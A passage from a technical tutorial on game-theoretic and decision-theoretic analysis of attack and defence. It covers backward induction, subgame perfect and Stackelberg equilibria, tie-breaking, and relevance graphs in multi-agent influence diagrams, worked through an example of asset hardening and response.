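The plan "server 2, then always server 2" is worth 6. If only the early shift changes its choice, the result drops to 0. If only the late shift changes its rule, the result is 6 or 0. No single change improves the plan, even though "server 1, then match" is worth 10.

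The fault is in the late shift's rule to guard server 2 even if the early shift is on server 1, a situation the plan never reaches. The rule does no harm while the early shift stays on server 2, but it makes moving the early shift to server 1 look worthless. Backward induction avoids this error because it finds the late shift's best choice in both situations before choosing for the early shift.

Checking each node therefore proves that a plan is best only if every rule gives the best choice, given the later rules, in every situation that some plan could reach. A plan can be best without meeting this condition. For example, "server 1, then always server 1" is also worth 10, although its rule is wrong when the early shift picks server 2.

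A simple precaution is to start from a plan that gives every option some probability. Lauritzen and Nilsson's procedure, single policy updating, improves one rule at a time. If both shifts start by choosing at random and the late shift's rule is updated first, the late shift faces each situation half the time, so its best rule is to match. The early shift then does best on server 1. If the procedure instead starts from "server 2, then always server 2", it can stop there immediately.

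Lauritzen and Nilsson prove that certain decision nodes, including the last decision under perfect recall, have a rule that is best whatever rules the other nodes use. An analyst can find this rule by optimising against any plan that gives every option a positive probability. They add that optimising against a deterministic plan may produce a different rule, and that this makes a proposition and a theorem published by Zhang, Qi and Poole in 1994 inaccurate.

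The symposium paper *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) contains a similar slip. Its Lemma 5 states that if one player has perfect recall and each of its rules is optimal for its current strategy, the whole strategy is optimal. The paper defines a rule as optimal if changing that rule alone brings no gain, so "server 2, then always server 2" meets the lemma's condition without being optimal. The proof assumes that an optimal rule for a later decision stays optimal when earlier choices change, but "always server 2" stops being optimal when the early shift moves from server 2 to server 1.

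The algorithm in the same paper avoids the problem for one player because it starts from a strategy that gives every option positive probability and solves the last decision first. *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008), written in 2002, restates the underlying result only for strategies that give every option positive probability.

Koller and Milch's 2003 journal article revised the definition of strategic relevance, which holds when the best rule at one decision can depend on the rule at another. Hammond and colleagues take their definition from that article and state it with an extra clause for situations of zero probability. Under this clause, an earlier decision is not relevant if the later rule can be made optimal again by changing it only in those situations.

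Hammond and colleagues print the clause with the probabilities that hold after the earlier decision has changed. On that wording, the late shift would still depend on the early one. After a move to server 1, any rule that keeps the old choice there sends the late shift to server 2. The clause works as intended with the probabilities from before the change, because "always server 2" agrees with "match" in the only situation that had arisen, and it is optimal after the move. Neither wording makes Lemma 5 true as stated in 2001, because the lemma's condition does not mention relevance. The lemma becomes true if "optimal" means best in every situation, reached or not.

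### Goals other than expected utility

Backward induction requires the value of a history to be the average of the values of its continuations. This holds for a cautious defender whose utility function gives extra weight to large losses, because the defender still averages utilities. The requirement fails for goals that concern the distribution of losses as a whole.

One such goal is to minimise the average loss in the worst 20% of cases, called conditional value at risk or expected shortfall. If the utilities in the alarm problem are amounts of money, a successful attack costs 200, or 230 if the defender also paid for a response.

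| Rule | Average loss | Chance of a successful attack | Average loss in the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| never respond | 60 | 0.30 | 200 |
| respond only on an alarm | 45 | 0.165 | 190.5 |
| always respond | 60 | 0.15 | 180 |

If the defender always responds, it loses 230 with probability 0.15 and 30 otherwise, so the average loss in the worst 20% of cases is (0.15 × 230 + 0.05 × 30) / 0.2 = 180. Always responding is the best rule on this measure.

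Now suppose the defender applies the same measure in each situation separately. After an alarm, an attack succeeds with probability 0.675 without a response and about 0.34 with one. Both probabilities are above 0.2, so the worst 20% of cases are all successful attacks, and responding only raises the loss from 200 to 230. After silence, the worst 20% of cases average a loss of 50 without a response and 55 with one. The defender would therefore hold back in both situations, although the best plan is to respond in both, and the average loss over the worst 20% of all cases would be 200 instead of 180.

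A standard formula avoids this problem by expressing the average of the worst 20% of a loss L as the minimum, over all numbers t, of t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / 0.2. For any fixed t, this expression is an ordinary expected value, so the analyst can use backward induction and repeat it for different values of t. With t = 30, the expected excess loss after an alarm is 67.5 with a response and 114.75 without. After silence it is 5 with a response and 8.5 without. Responding is better in both situations, and the formula gives 30 + 0.15 × 200 / 0.2 = 180. Longer problems need a larger calculation because the excess over t depends on the total loss. Each decision therefore has to take account of the losses so far, and the utility is no longer a sum of separate parts.

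A limit on risk causes a different difficulty, because the best rule may then be a randomised one. Suppose the defender wants to maximise expected utility while keeping the chance of a successful attack at or below 0.16. Responding only to an alarm gives a chance of 0.165, which is too high, so the best rule without randomising is always to respond, with an expected utility of −60. If the defender instead always responds to an alarm and responds to silence with probability 1/3, the chance of a successful attack is exactly 0.16 and the expected utility rises to −50.

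The defender may not want to follow this plan when the time comes. After silence, the chance of a successful attack is only 0.05 without a response, so a defender that applied the limit to its present situation would see no reason to respond. After an alarm, the chance exceeds the limit even with a response. The 0.16 limit covers both situations together, so the right choice in one depends on how much of the limit the other uses. To get the −50, the defender has to choose the whole rule in advance and keep to it.

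## Solving attack and defence phases when every move is seen

Suppose the defender and the attacker take turns, each sees every earlier move, and each knows the other's utilities and probabilities. Backward induction then works much as it does for one decision-maker, except that each step maximises the utility of the player who moves at that step.

### One defence and one attack

Write ψ_D(d, a) and ψ_A(d, a) for the defender's and the attacker's expected utility when the defence is d and the attack is a, averaged over success and failure. The attacker sees d before moving, so its best reply is a rule with one entry for each defence:

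a*(d) = the attack a that maximises ψ_A(d, a)

The defender can work out this rule in advance, and chooses

d* = the defence d that maximises ψ_D(d, a*(d))

Unlike in the simultaneous problem, the attack in the second formula changes with d.

In the running example without the response, the attacker expects 60 from attacking a soft (unhardened) asset and −60 from attacking a hardened one, so it attacks only a soft one. The defender gets −160 if it leaves the asset soft and −100 if it hardens it, so it hardens the asset and the attacker does not attack. Years without an attack would not be evidence that the hardening was unnecessary.

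### Adding a response

With a response r after the attack, the recursion has three steps:

r*(d, a) = the response r that maximises ψ_D(d, a, r)

a*(d) = the attack a that maximises ψ_A(d, a, r*(d, a))

d* = the defence d that maximises ψ_D(d, a*(d), r*(d, a*(d)))

| Decision | Situation | Expected utility of the player who moves | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond | soft, attack | respond −110, hold back −160 | respond |
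| Respond | soft, no attack | respond −30, hold back 0 | hold back |
| Respond | hardened, attack | respond −150, hold back −140 | hold back |
| Respond | hardened, no attack | respond −130, hold back −100 | hold back |
| Attack | soft | attack −20, stay away 0 | stay away |
| Attack | hardened | attack −60, stay away 0 | stay away |
| Harden | start | harden −100, leave 0 | leave |

The later phase reverses the defender's first choice. The defender no longer needs to harden, because the attacker foresees a response to an attack on a soft asset and does not attack. Although never used, the response raises the defender's utility from −100 to 0 by being available. It would be worth giving up as much as 100 units of utility in advance to keep a response team on call.

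This works only if the attacker knows about the response. An unaware attacker expects 60 from a soft asset and attacks it, leaving the defender with −110, slightly worse than hardening. If the attacker is unaware with probability q, leaving the asset soft is worth −110q to the defender, which is better than hardening unless q is above about 0.91.

Rios and Rios Insua point out that the method requires each side to know the other's utilities and probabilities, to know that the other knows its own, and so on. They consider this unrealistic in counterterrorism, where both sides try to conceal such information.

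In their own version, the defender moves last, after seeing the outcome s of the attack, and chooses the response r that maximises its utility u_D(d, s, r). This choice involves no probabilities because s is already known. Backward induction averages over outcomes one step later, when the attacker compares its attacks.

Wang and Neil apply the recursion to longer sequences, such as their working-week example with five decisions. The algorithm printed in their paper computes the attacker's choice at odd-numbered steps and the defender's at even-numbered ones. In their notation the defender moves at the odd steps, so the two branches need to be swapped.

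### Threats that a player would not carry out

A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. The example with the response has a second Nash equilibrium, in which the defender hardens:

- The attacker's strategy is to attack a soft asset and stay away from a hardened one.
- The defender's strategy is to harden, and to respond only to an attack on a soft asset.

If the defender leaves the asset soft, this attacker attacks and the defender gets at best −110, so the defender's best response is to harden the asset, for −100. The attacker can do no better than stay away from a hardened asset. Neither player gains by changing its strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if the defender did leave the asset soft, the attacker would lose 20 by carrying out its threat to attack. An analyst who looks for any Nash equilibrium may find this one and advise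 the defender to spend 100 unnecessarily.

Defenders can bluff too. Suppose the response costs 90 instead of 30, and the defender does not harden the asset but announces that it will respond to any attack. An attacker that believes this expects −20 from attacking, so it stays away. This is again a Nash equilibrium, and the defender gets 0. But once an attack has happened, the defender would get −170 by responding and −160 by holding back. An attacker that works this out will attack, leaving the defender with −160. Under backward induction, the defender would hold back after an attack, so its best choice is to harden the asset, which gives it −100.

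Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes both cases. A subgame is the part of a game from some point onwards, and when the players see every move, a subgame starts at every point in the tree. A strategy profile is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* (2007) traces backward induction in games to Kuhn in 1953 and subgame perfection to Selten in 1965. When some moves are hidden, subgames start at fewer points, and the definition needs more care.

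### Why the procedure gives an equilibrium

In any finite game where the players see every move, backward induction produces a subgame perfect equilibrium. The proof works backward from the end of the tree. Once no moves are left, nobody has anything to change. At any earlier point, we assume that nobody can gain by changing strategy in any subgame that starts one step later. Let v_i(x) be player i's expected utility after move x if everyone then follows the strategies that the procedure found.

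- **A chance event comes next.** Its probabilities are fixed. No player can gain in any of the subgames that may follow, so no player can gain on average.
- **Player i moves next, and another player changes its strategy.** The change affects only the later subgames, where by assumption it brings no gain.
- **Player i moves next and changes its own strategy.** After any move x, changes to its later choices give it at most v_i(x), by assumption. The procedure has already picked the move with the highest v_i(x), so player i cannot gain either.

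The proof uses only the fact that each choice is best for the player making it, given everyone's later choices. A strategy profile is therefore subgame perfect exactly when no player, at any point in the tree, can do better from that point onwards by changing only its choice there. This is the one-deviation principle. In the running example, seven comparisons are enough to check a profile. The equilibrium in which the defender hardens fails one of them, because after "leave" the attacker gains 20 by staying away.

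The principle is consistent with the example of the two shifts guarding two servers, because it applies to changes measured from the point where they happen, not from the start of the problem.

Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, prove a stronger result for games without chance events. If backward induction may break ties in any way, its possible outputs are exactly the subgame perfect equilibria. This result applies to the running example, because averaging over success and failure removes its only chance event. Finiteness matters because a player with infinitely many options may have no best one. *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2021) notes that such games may have no subgame perfect equilibrium, and shows that they do have one if they have finitely many possible outcomes.

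### What "optimal" means with two players

Wang and Neil write that when the two sides take turns deciding, the best decision in each phase can lead to the "global optimal decision set for the whole adversarial problem". This is correct if "optimal" means that each choice is the best reply for the player making it, but not if it means the best joint outcome. Without the response, backward induction gives −100 to the defender and 0 to the attacker. If the defender left the asset soft and the attacker stayed away, both would get 0, which is better for the defender and no worse for the attacker. They cannot reach that outcome, because the attacker would gain 60 by attacking.

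The procedure can also miss a better result that the defender could get by committing to a response before the attack. With a response cost of 90, a defender that could make this commitment would get 0 instead of −100. The procedure excludes this commitment because it lets the defender choose again after the attack.

Wang and Neil note that their solution is not necessarily a Nash equilibrium, because it uses the defender's estimates of the attacker's utilities and probabilities, which may be wrong.

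### Ties

Ties do no harm to a single decision-maker, but with two players, the way one breaks a tie can change the other's best choice. Suppose success is worth 125 to the attacker instead of 200, and there is no response. The attacker then expects 0.8 × 125 − 100 = 0 from attacking a soft asset, the same as from staying away. This gives two subgame perfect solutions. If the attacker stays away, a soft asset is worth 0 to the defender, who should leave it soft. If the attacker attacks, a soft asset is worth −160 to the defender, who should harden it and accept −100.

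A small change in the figures removes the tie but does not settle the problem. The attacker stays away if success is worth 124 and attacks if it is worth 126, so a difference that hardly matters to the attacker leaves the defender 100 worse off. Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, makes this point in general and concludes that small perturbations are not a reasonable way to break ties. Megiddo suggests that a player could break ties by considering how each option affects the other player. A tied choice is "friendly" if it is the best of the tied options for the other player, and a player might be friendly only to those who have been friendly to it.

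The defender can use its own ties in a similar way. If a success is again worth 200 to the attacker and the response costs exactly 80, the defender gets −160 after an attack on a soft asset whether or not it responds. If its rule is to respond, the attacker does not attack and the defender gets 0. If its rule is not to respond, the attacker attacks soft assets, so the defender has to harden and gets −100. The rule to respond is credible because, after an attack, responding leaves the defender no worse off than not responding.

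A tie of this kind occurs in an example by Wang and Neil in which each side picks a level from 0 to 3. Against a level-2 attack, the defender can pay 100 for a final defence that stops it or accept a loss of 100. Wang and Neil give each option probability one half. If the first defence was at level 3, the attacker then does not attack, and the defender's utility is 0. If the defender always accepted the loss instead, a level-2 attack would cost the attacker 100 and gain it 100, so the attacker would also be indifferent and the defender's utility could be 0 or −100.

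Research on defend-then-attack (Stackelberg) games uses two conventions. In a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, and in a *weak* one it breaks them against the defender. One argument for the strong convention, though it may sound naive, is that the defender can sometimes break the tie by spending slightly more. Suppose the defender can choose how much to spend on hardening, and spending x lowers the chance of a successful attack from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.006x. Success is again worth 200 to the attacker. At x = 50 the chance is 0.5 and the attacker is indifferent. Under the strong convention the defender spends 50 and gets −50. Under the weak convention, spending exactly 50 brings an attack and a payoff of −150, while spending any more deters the attacker. The weak equilibrium does not exist, because for any amount above 50 the defender could spend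 slightly less and still deter the attack. But the defender can get as close to −50 as it likes.

*Pure or Unstable* (2026) cites a theorem by von Stengel and Zamir that extends this argument to most games in which the first mover can commit to a randomised strategy. In these games, the first mover can get almost the full value without relying on a favourable tie. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) finds that an equilibrium with favourable ties always exists when players use convex risk measures, but adds that this alone does not justify assuming such ties.

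Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that security problems can be among the exceptions. The attacker in these problems is often indifferent between several targets, because an efficient plan protects no target more than it needs to. Restrictions on patrol routes or schedules can then prevent the small adjustment that would break the tie.

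In their example, a defender has one patrol, four targets and four permitted schedules. The strong equilibrium uses three of the schedules with probability 1/3 each and assumes that the attacker picks target 2, for a value of −1/3. But any slight change to the plan makes some other target more attractive, and the defender then gets at most about −2/3. Splitting the patrol about equally between the first and fourth schedules guarantees almost −1/2. The favourable assumption therefore overstates the defender's value and selects the wrong plan. Guo and colleagues note that two systems in use, one at Los Angeles airport and one for the US Federal Air Marshal Service, build on the strong convention.

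Apt and Simon show that all subgame perfect equilibria give the same payoffs, however ties are broken, if every player is indifferent between two strategies whenever the player choosing between them is. Games in which one side's gain is the other's loss meet this condition. The running example does not, because the attacker's costs do not benefit the defender. For such problems, the analyst should solve the game with ties broken each way and report both values.

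### Play after a surprising move

Backward induction assumes that everyone will choose rationally from now on, whatever has happened so far. Critics ask why a player should still believe this after an opponent has made a move that the theory rules out.

The usual test case is the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. In Apt and Simon's version, stopping at successive turns gives the two players (1, 0), (0, 2), (3, 1), (2, 4), (5, 3) and (4, 6), and if nobody stops they get (6, 5). At the last turn, player 2 stops to get 6 instead of 5. Player 1 foresees this and stops one turn earlier to get 5 instead of 4. The same reasoning applies at every turn back to the first, so player 1 stops immediately and the players get (1, 0), although every outcome from the third turn on is better for both.

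Now suppose player 1 continues. Player 2 has just seen an irrational move and may expect more. Continuing may then be worthwhile for player 2, and if player 1 foresees this, it has a reason to continue in the first place. Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, argues that a rational player stays on the predicted path because of what would happen if it left, and that the other players would be foolish to ignore this evidence of irrationality if it did leave. Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, shows that rationality cannot be common belief throughout every play of a game. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) raises a further doubt because past irrationality may affect a player's present choices.

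The main reply is a theorem in Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), which shows that play follows the backward-induction path if the players' rationality is common knowledge. Critics attack the theorem's assumption that players are rational even at points they know play will not reach.

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, shows that the centipede game does not need this assumption. It is enough that, at the start, the players commonly know that everyone will choose rationally at the points play actually reaches. Suppose the last point that play could reach under this common knowledge is not the first point. The player who moves just before it then knows that the game will end there, and would do better to stop one step sooner. Play must therefore end at the first point. Aumann adds that the result does not hold for games in general, and that "knowledge"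 here means certainty, not merely belief with probability 1.

Other replies weaken the assumption. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* assumes common belief in rationality only at the start, and only until someone makes an irrational move. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, show that each player needs to know only that the others are rational at later points in the game.

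These replies support the prediction about how play will go, but they are less useful to a defender who has already seen it fail. This does not matter if the attacker has no moves left. In the running example, responding to an attack on a soft asset gives −110 instead of −160, whether the attacker was rational, mistaken or reckless.

In longer problems, it matters that the method does not revise the attacker's utilities after an unexpected attack. In Wang and Neil's working-week example, the solution predicts no attack on Tuesday, but they suppose that a 24-hour attack comes anyway. The method takes the attack as an observation and raises Wednesday's protection from 12 hours to 24. With the attacker's utilities unchanged, it again predicts no attack for Thursday, but in their scenario a 12-hour attack follows.

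A defender can treat a surprising attack as a mistake and expect rational choices from then on, as backward induction does, or it can look for aims that would make the attack sensible, which game theorists call forward induction. Suppose that in the running example the attacker attacks a soft asset despite an expected loss of 20, and that the same problem will arise again next month. If the attack was a one-off mistake, the defender should still leave the asset soft. But the attack would make sense if success were worth 300 to the attacker, because it would then expect 0.4 × 300 − 100 = 20 even if the defender responds. Such an attacker would attack a soft asset again, leaving the defender with −110, but would not attack a hardened one, where it would expect −40. Because hardening costs 100 for certain, the defender should harden only if it is more than about 91% sure of this second explanation.

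## Which decisions have to be solved first

When every player sees every earlier move, the analyst solves the decisions from last to first. If some moves are hidden, this order can fail, and an earlier decision may have to be solved before a later one.

In an example from Koller and Milch, Alice wants a patio with an ocean view, but her neighbour Bob's tree is in the way, and she considers poisoning it. Bob cannot tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether the tree looks sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor, who makes the tree less likely to die over the winter. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether the doctor came but not how healthy the tree is.

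Alice cannot solve the patio decision first, even though it comes last in time, because she needs Bob's rule to interpret a doctor's visit. If Bob calls a doctor only when the tree looks sick, she can infer from a visit that the tree may die, but if he calls one every year, she can infer nothing. Bob does not need either of her rules, because he sees the tree's condition and does not care about the patio. Bob's call is therefore solved first, then the patio, then the poison.

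Simultaneous moves can also have a solving order. Suppose a defender secretly chooses insurance for an asset while an attacker decides whether to attack it. The attacker's gain does not depend on the insurance, so the analyst can solve the attack decision first and then the insurance decision.

### Relying on a rule

Decision B is strategically relevant to decision A, and A is said to rely on B, if the best rule at A can depend on the rule used at B. In Koller and Milch's definition, A relies on B if some rule at A is optimal for one strategy profile but not for another that differs only in the rule at B. Later versions of the definition add the clause discussed earlier for situations with zero probability.

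B's rule matters, not the particular choice B makes. In the running example, a defender who sees an attack on a soft asset should respond, however often the attacker attacks. A defender who cannot see the attack should respond only if its probability is above 0.375, and so needs to know the attacker's rule.

### Open and blocked paths

Koller and Milch check for relevance by applying a test called d-separation to the diagram. It shows whether learning one quantity could tell us anything about another. Trying every pair of profiles instead would take far too long.

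A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. Each node in the middle of a path either lets information through or blocks it, depending on how the arrows meet there and whether the player knows the node's value.

| Pattern | Example | Middle node unknown | Middle node known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Attack → Success → Loss | open | blocked |
| Fork | Alarm ← Attack → Success | open | blocked |
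| Collider | Attack → Alarm ← Storm | blocked | open |

In the chain, an attack affects the loss only if it succeeds, so a defender who knows whether it succeeded learns nothing more about the loss from knowing about the attack. In the fork, an alarm is evidence that an attack succeeded, but if the defender already knows whether an attack took place, the alarm adds no evidence about its success.

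A collider, unlike a chain or a fork, blocks the path between its causes until the player observes it or something downstream of it. Suppose attacks and storms each happen on one night in ten, independently, and the alarm sounds whenever at least one of them happens and never otherwise. Without information about the alarm, learning that there is a storm doesn't change the probability of an attack. If the defender hears the alarm, that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. If the defender then learns that there is a storm, it falls back to 0.1, because the storm explains the alarm. A guard's note that the alarm rang would also open the path, since the note is downstream of the alarm.

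A path is blocked unless every node between its ends is open, and two nodes are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, online 2013) shows that d-separated nodes are independent for every set of probabilities that fits the graph, and that if two nodes are not d-separated, at least one such set makes them dependent. The paper also shows that the check can skip paths that visit a node twice.

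### The test for relevance

To find out whether decision A relies on decision B, the analyst takes four steps.

1. Add a dummy parent to B. Its values stand for the different rules that B's player might use.
2. List the utility nodes that belong to A's player and lie downstream of A. The choice at A cannot change any others.
3. Mark as known A itself and everything that its player knows when choosing.
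4. Look for an open path from the dummy parent to any utility node on the list.

If there is an open path, B is *s-reachable* from A. Geiger and colleagues introduced the dummy parent to find which probability tables can affect the answer to a question. A decision rule has the same form as a probability table, so the method also works for decision rules.

In the running example, the defender sees both Harden and Attack before responding. To test whether Respond relies on Attack, we add a dummy parent to Attack and mark Harden, Attack and Respond as known. The defender's utilities downstream of Respond are the response cost and the loss. The path dummy → Attack → Success → Loss is blocked because Attack is a known node in the middle of a chain. The path dummy → Attack ← Harden → Success → Loss is open at Attack, a known collider, but blocked at Harden, a known fork. Respond therefore does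 not rely on Attack.

In the other direction, the attacker knows Harden and its own choice but not the response, so the path dummy → Respond → Success → Gain is open and Attack relies on Respond.

The test also shows that a player with perfect recall never needs its own earlier decision rules to solve a later decision, because what it remembers blocks every path from the dummy parent.

### Relevance graphs for five versions of the example

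A relevance graph has one node for each decision and an arrow from A to B if B is s-reachable from A. The arrow points to the decision that must be solved first. This direction follows Koller and Milch's 2001 paper. Their 2003 article reverses the arrows, and other authors use either direction, so the direction is worth checking before reading a published graph.

| Version | Arrows in the relevance graph | Solving order |
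|---|---|---|
| Defender sees the attack | Harden → Attack, Harden → Respond, Attack → Respond | Respond, Attack, Harden |
| Defender does not see the attack | the same three, and Respond → Attack | Attack and Respond together, then Harden |
| Defender hears only a noisy alarm | the same three, and Respond → Attack | Attack and Respond together, then Harden |
| Defender sees the breach, which alone determines the loss | the same three | Respond, Attack, Harden |
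| Hardening depends on the asset's secret value; no response | Harden → Attack, Attack → Harden | Harden and Attack together |

When the defender sees the attack, the graph has no cycle and the solving order is the reverse of time.

If there is no arrow from Attack to Respond, the defender must choose a response without knowing whether the attacker has attacked, and the path dummy → Attack → Success → Loss is open. The best response then depends on how often the attacker attacks, and the best attack depends on how often the defender responds. Neither decision can be solved first, even though the attack happens before the response. The next section covers how to solve such cycles by treating the decisions in them as one smaller game.

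Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, describe a similar problem in which a deterrer threatens to retaliate against any attack and the adversary cannot tell whether it is bluffing. Retaliation would cost each side 1,000. Attacking a bluffer gains the adversary 1 and costs the deterrer 1. If there is no attack, a deterrer whose threat is real gains 1 and a bluffer gains nothing. The deterrer should therefore make a real threat if the adversary will hold off, and bluff if it will attack. The adversary should hold off if the threat is real, and attack if it is a bluff. Each side's best rule depends on the other's, and there are two equilibria in which neither side randomises. This cycle of dependence disappears if the adversary can see whether the threat is real. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is then for the deterrer to make a real threat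 and the adversary not to attack.

Suppose the defender has the alarm from the earlier example, which is right 90% of the time. The defender still needs to know the attacker's rule, because Attack is unobserved and the path through Success remains open. For a soft asset, the defender should never respond if the attack probability is below 1/16, respond only to an alarm if it is between 1/16 and 27/32, and always respond if it is higher. A better alarm widens the middle range, but the cycle remains unless the alarm is perfect.

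**The defender sees the breach.** Suppose instead that the defender responds after a breach, as in the depot problem. For a cost of 30, it can recover half of what the attacker took, which reduces its loss from 200 to 100 and the attacker's gain by 100. The defender knows whether there was a breach, but not whether there was an attack. Because it observes Breach, the path dummy → Attack → Breach → Loss is now blocked. Responding to a breach gives the defender −130 instead of −200, whatever the attack probability was. Koller and Milch call such information "perfect enough".

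The rest follows by backward induction. The attacker expects 0.8 × 100 − 100 = −20 from attacking a soft asset, so it does not attack, and the defender can leave the asset soft. If the response reduced only the defender's loss, for example by restoring files from a backup, Attack would no longer rely on Respond. The attacker would then expect 60 from attacking a soft asset and would attack it. The defender would expect 0.8 × (−130) = −104, slightly worse than the −100 from hardening.

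There is no cycle only because the breach alone determines the loss. If some attacks also leave hidden access behind, the diagram needs an arrow from Attack to Loss. That arrow creates a path that bypasses Breach, and the cycle returns.

The response can be solved separately here, but a game tree does not show this. After a period without a breach, the defender cannot tell a failed attack from no attack, so the tree's nodes for these two cases share an information set and no subgame starts at either. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond and colleagues point out that a diagram often has more parts that can be solved separately than the corresponding tree.

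**Hardening reveals something about the asset.** Suppose the asset is worth either 300 or 100 to both the defender and the attacker, with equal probability, and only the defender knows which. The attacker sees whether the defender has hardened the asset, and there is no response. The attacker's test now has the open path dummy → Harden ← Value → Gain, because the attacker knows Harden, which is a collider, and does not know Value, which is a fork.

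The attacker sees whether an asset is hardened, but it also needs to know how the defender chooses which assets to harden. Attacking a soft asset has an expected gain of 0.8 × 300 − 100 = 140 if the asset is valuable and 0.8 × 100 − 100 = −20 if it is cheap. If the defender hardens every valuable asset and no cheap ones, a soft asset must be cheap, and the attacker should not attack it. If the defender hardens both kinds equally often, a soft asset is worth 200 on average, and the attacker should attack it for an expected gain of 60. If the defender never hardens cheap assets, the attacker should attack soft assets when more than one in seven valuable assets is left soft.

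The defender's best rule also depends on the attacker's. If the attacker attacks soft assets, the defender should harden valuable ones, because −100 is better than −240, and leave low-value ones soft, because −80 is better than −100. But then the attacker should avoid attacking soft assets. If the attacker does that, the defender has no reason to harden anything, and soft assets become worth attacking again.

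The cycle exists only if the secret's value affects the attacker. If the value changed only the defender's loss, the path from Value would not reach the attacker's utilities, and Attack would not rely on Harden. Hammond and colleagues make the same change to their hiring example. The hiring system cannot see whether an applicant is hard-working, so its best decision depends on which applicants choose to go to university, unless the firm cares only about the degree.

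Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use relevance graphs to judge when cooperating AI agents can each learn on their own. Agents left to coordinate without guidance rely on one another in a cycle, so they may learn rules that do not match. In the paper's diagrams, giving a guidance signal to only one agent removes the cycle.

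### What the test guarantees

The test is sound, meaning that if B is not s-reachable from A, then A does not rely on B, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. The same holds for groups of decisions. If A relies on neither B nor C, the best rule at A stays best when both of their rules change, because the analyst can change them one at a time and neither change affects it.

The test is also complete, but in a weaker sense. If B is s-reachable from A, some set of numbers on the same graph makes A rely on B, though the analyst's own numbers may not. In the version with an unseen attack, suppose the response costs 90. It saves the defender at most 80 on average, so holding back is best however often the attacker attacks. The graph still shows a cycle because the test uses only the arrows. The analyst can fix the response rule at "hold back", turn Respond into a chance node, and solve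 the rest in order. Even at the original cost of 30, the cycle matters only for a soft asset, since responding on a hardened one saves 20.

Which decisions rely on which also depends on what counts as a best rule. Hammond and colleagues show that the standard test matches subgame perfection. If players only have to give best responses to each other, a decision also relies on any rule that affects which situations arise. Respond would then rely on Attack even when the defender sees the attack, because any rule for responding to attacks, including a bluff like the defender's in the previous section, is a best response to an attacker that never attacks.

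*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) applies the same definitions of reliance and s-reachability to causal models with a single decision-maker, which it treats as a simpler case of the same problem.

### Information a player can ignore

Each extra quantity a player knows multiplies the number of entries in its decision rule, so unnecessary information makes a problem much larger. Milch and Koller call a known quantity *ignorable* at a decision if some best rule does not use it, whatever the probabilities, utilities and other decision rules are. The test is like the one for relevance, but starts from the quantity itself instead of a dummy parent. The quantity is ignorable if every path from it to the player's utilities that the decision can affect is blocked, given the player's choice and everything else the player knows.

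When the defender sees whether a breach occurred before responding, Harden is ignorable at Respond, because hardening affects the remaining loss only through the breach. The response rule then needs two entries instead of four. When the defender sees the attack but must respond before knowing whether it will succeed, Harden is not ignorable, because hardening still affects the chance of success.

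If we remove ignorable information arcs, every Nash equilibrium of the smaller diagram is also an equilibrium of the original. This requires that no player's own decisions rely on each other in a cycle, which perfect recall ensures. A later section covers defenders without perfect recall.

With several players, removing information arcs one at a time may leave unnecessary ones in place. Suppose the guard and the attacker at the two gates can both see whether a flag is flying, and the flag affects neither side's results. Neither can safely ignore the flag while the other might use it to choose a gate. But if both ignore it, neither gains by using it. Milch and Koller therefore start with no information arcs and add back only those that a player could use, until no more are needed.

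This can greatly reduce the number of situations a decision-maker has to consider. In one example, landowners on both sides of a new road build in turn, row by row, and each sees everything built in earlier rows. With three types of building and three types of land, an owner in the tenth row may face 3¹⁹ situations, more than a billion. Removing arcs one at a time doesn't help, because each owner wants to predict what the neighbour across the road will build, and that neighbour sees the same buildings. If the method starts with no arcs, each owner needs to know at most three things, the type of its own land and the two buildings in the previous row, which gives at most 27 situations.

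The smaller diagram may lack some of the original equilibria, including the best one. In another of Milch and Koller's examples, a film star wants to eat at the better of two restaurants but does not know which it is. A robot knows, but cares only about eating where the star does. The star sees where the robot goes. Both do best if the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows. But if the star will follow the robot anywhere, the robot gains nothing by using what it knows, so the test marks the arc carrying that knowledge as ignorable. Once the analyst removes the arc, the star learns nothing from the robot's choice, and the best equilibrium is lost. An analyst who wants to compare all the equilibria should keep such arcs.

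### The cost of finding the order

Building the relevance graph takes one search for each decision. The search starts from the utilities that the decision affects and follows open paths outwards, noting every decision whose dummy parent it could reach. With the algorithm from Geiger and colleagues, the work for one search is proportional to the number of arrows. The running example, with nine nodes and eleven arrows, needs three searches. Koller and Milch state that the time to build the whole graph grows with the square of the number of nodes.

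The search uses only the arrows, so the analyst can find the solving order before estimating any probabilities or utilities. This also makes it easy to compare possible diagrams. For example, before collecting any data on a sensor that detects breaches, the analyst can check whether adding it would remove a cycle.

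## When a move is hidden from the other side

When the defender cannot see whether an attack is under way, Attack and Respond form a cycle, so the analyst cannot solve either one first.

For a soft asset in the running example, the two sides face these expected utilities, with the defender's first.

| | Attacker attacks | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Defender responds | −110, −20 | −30, 0 |
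| Defender holds back | −160, 60 | 0, 0 |

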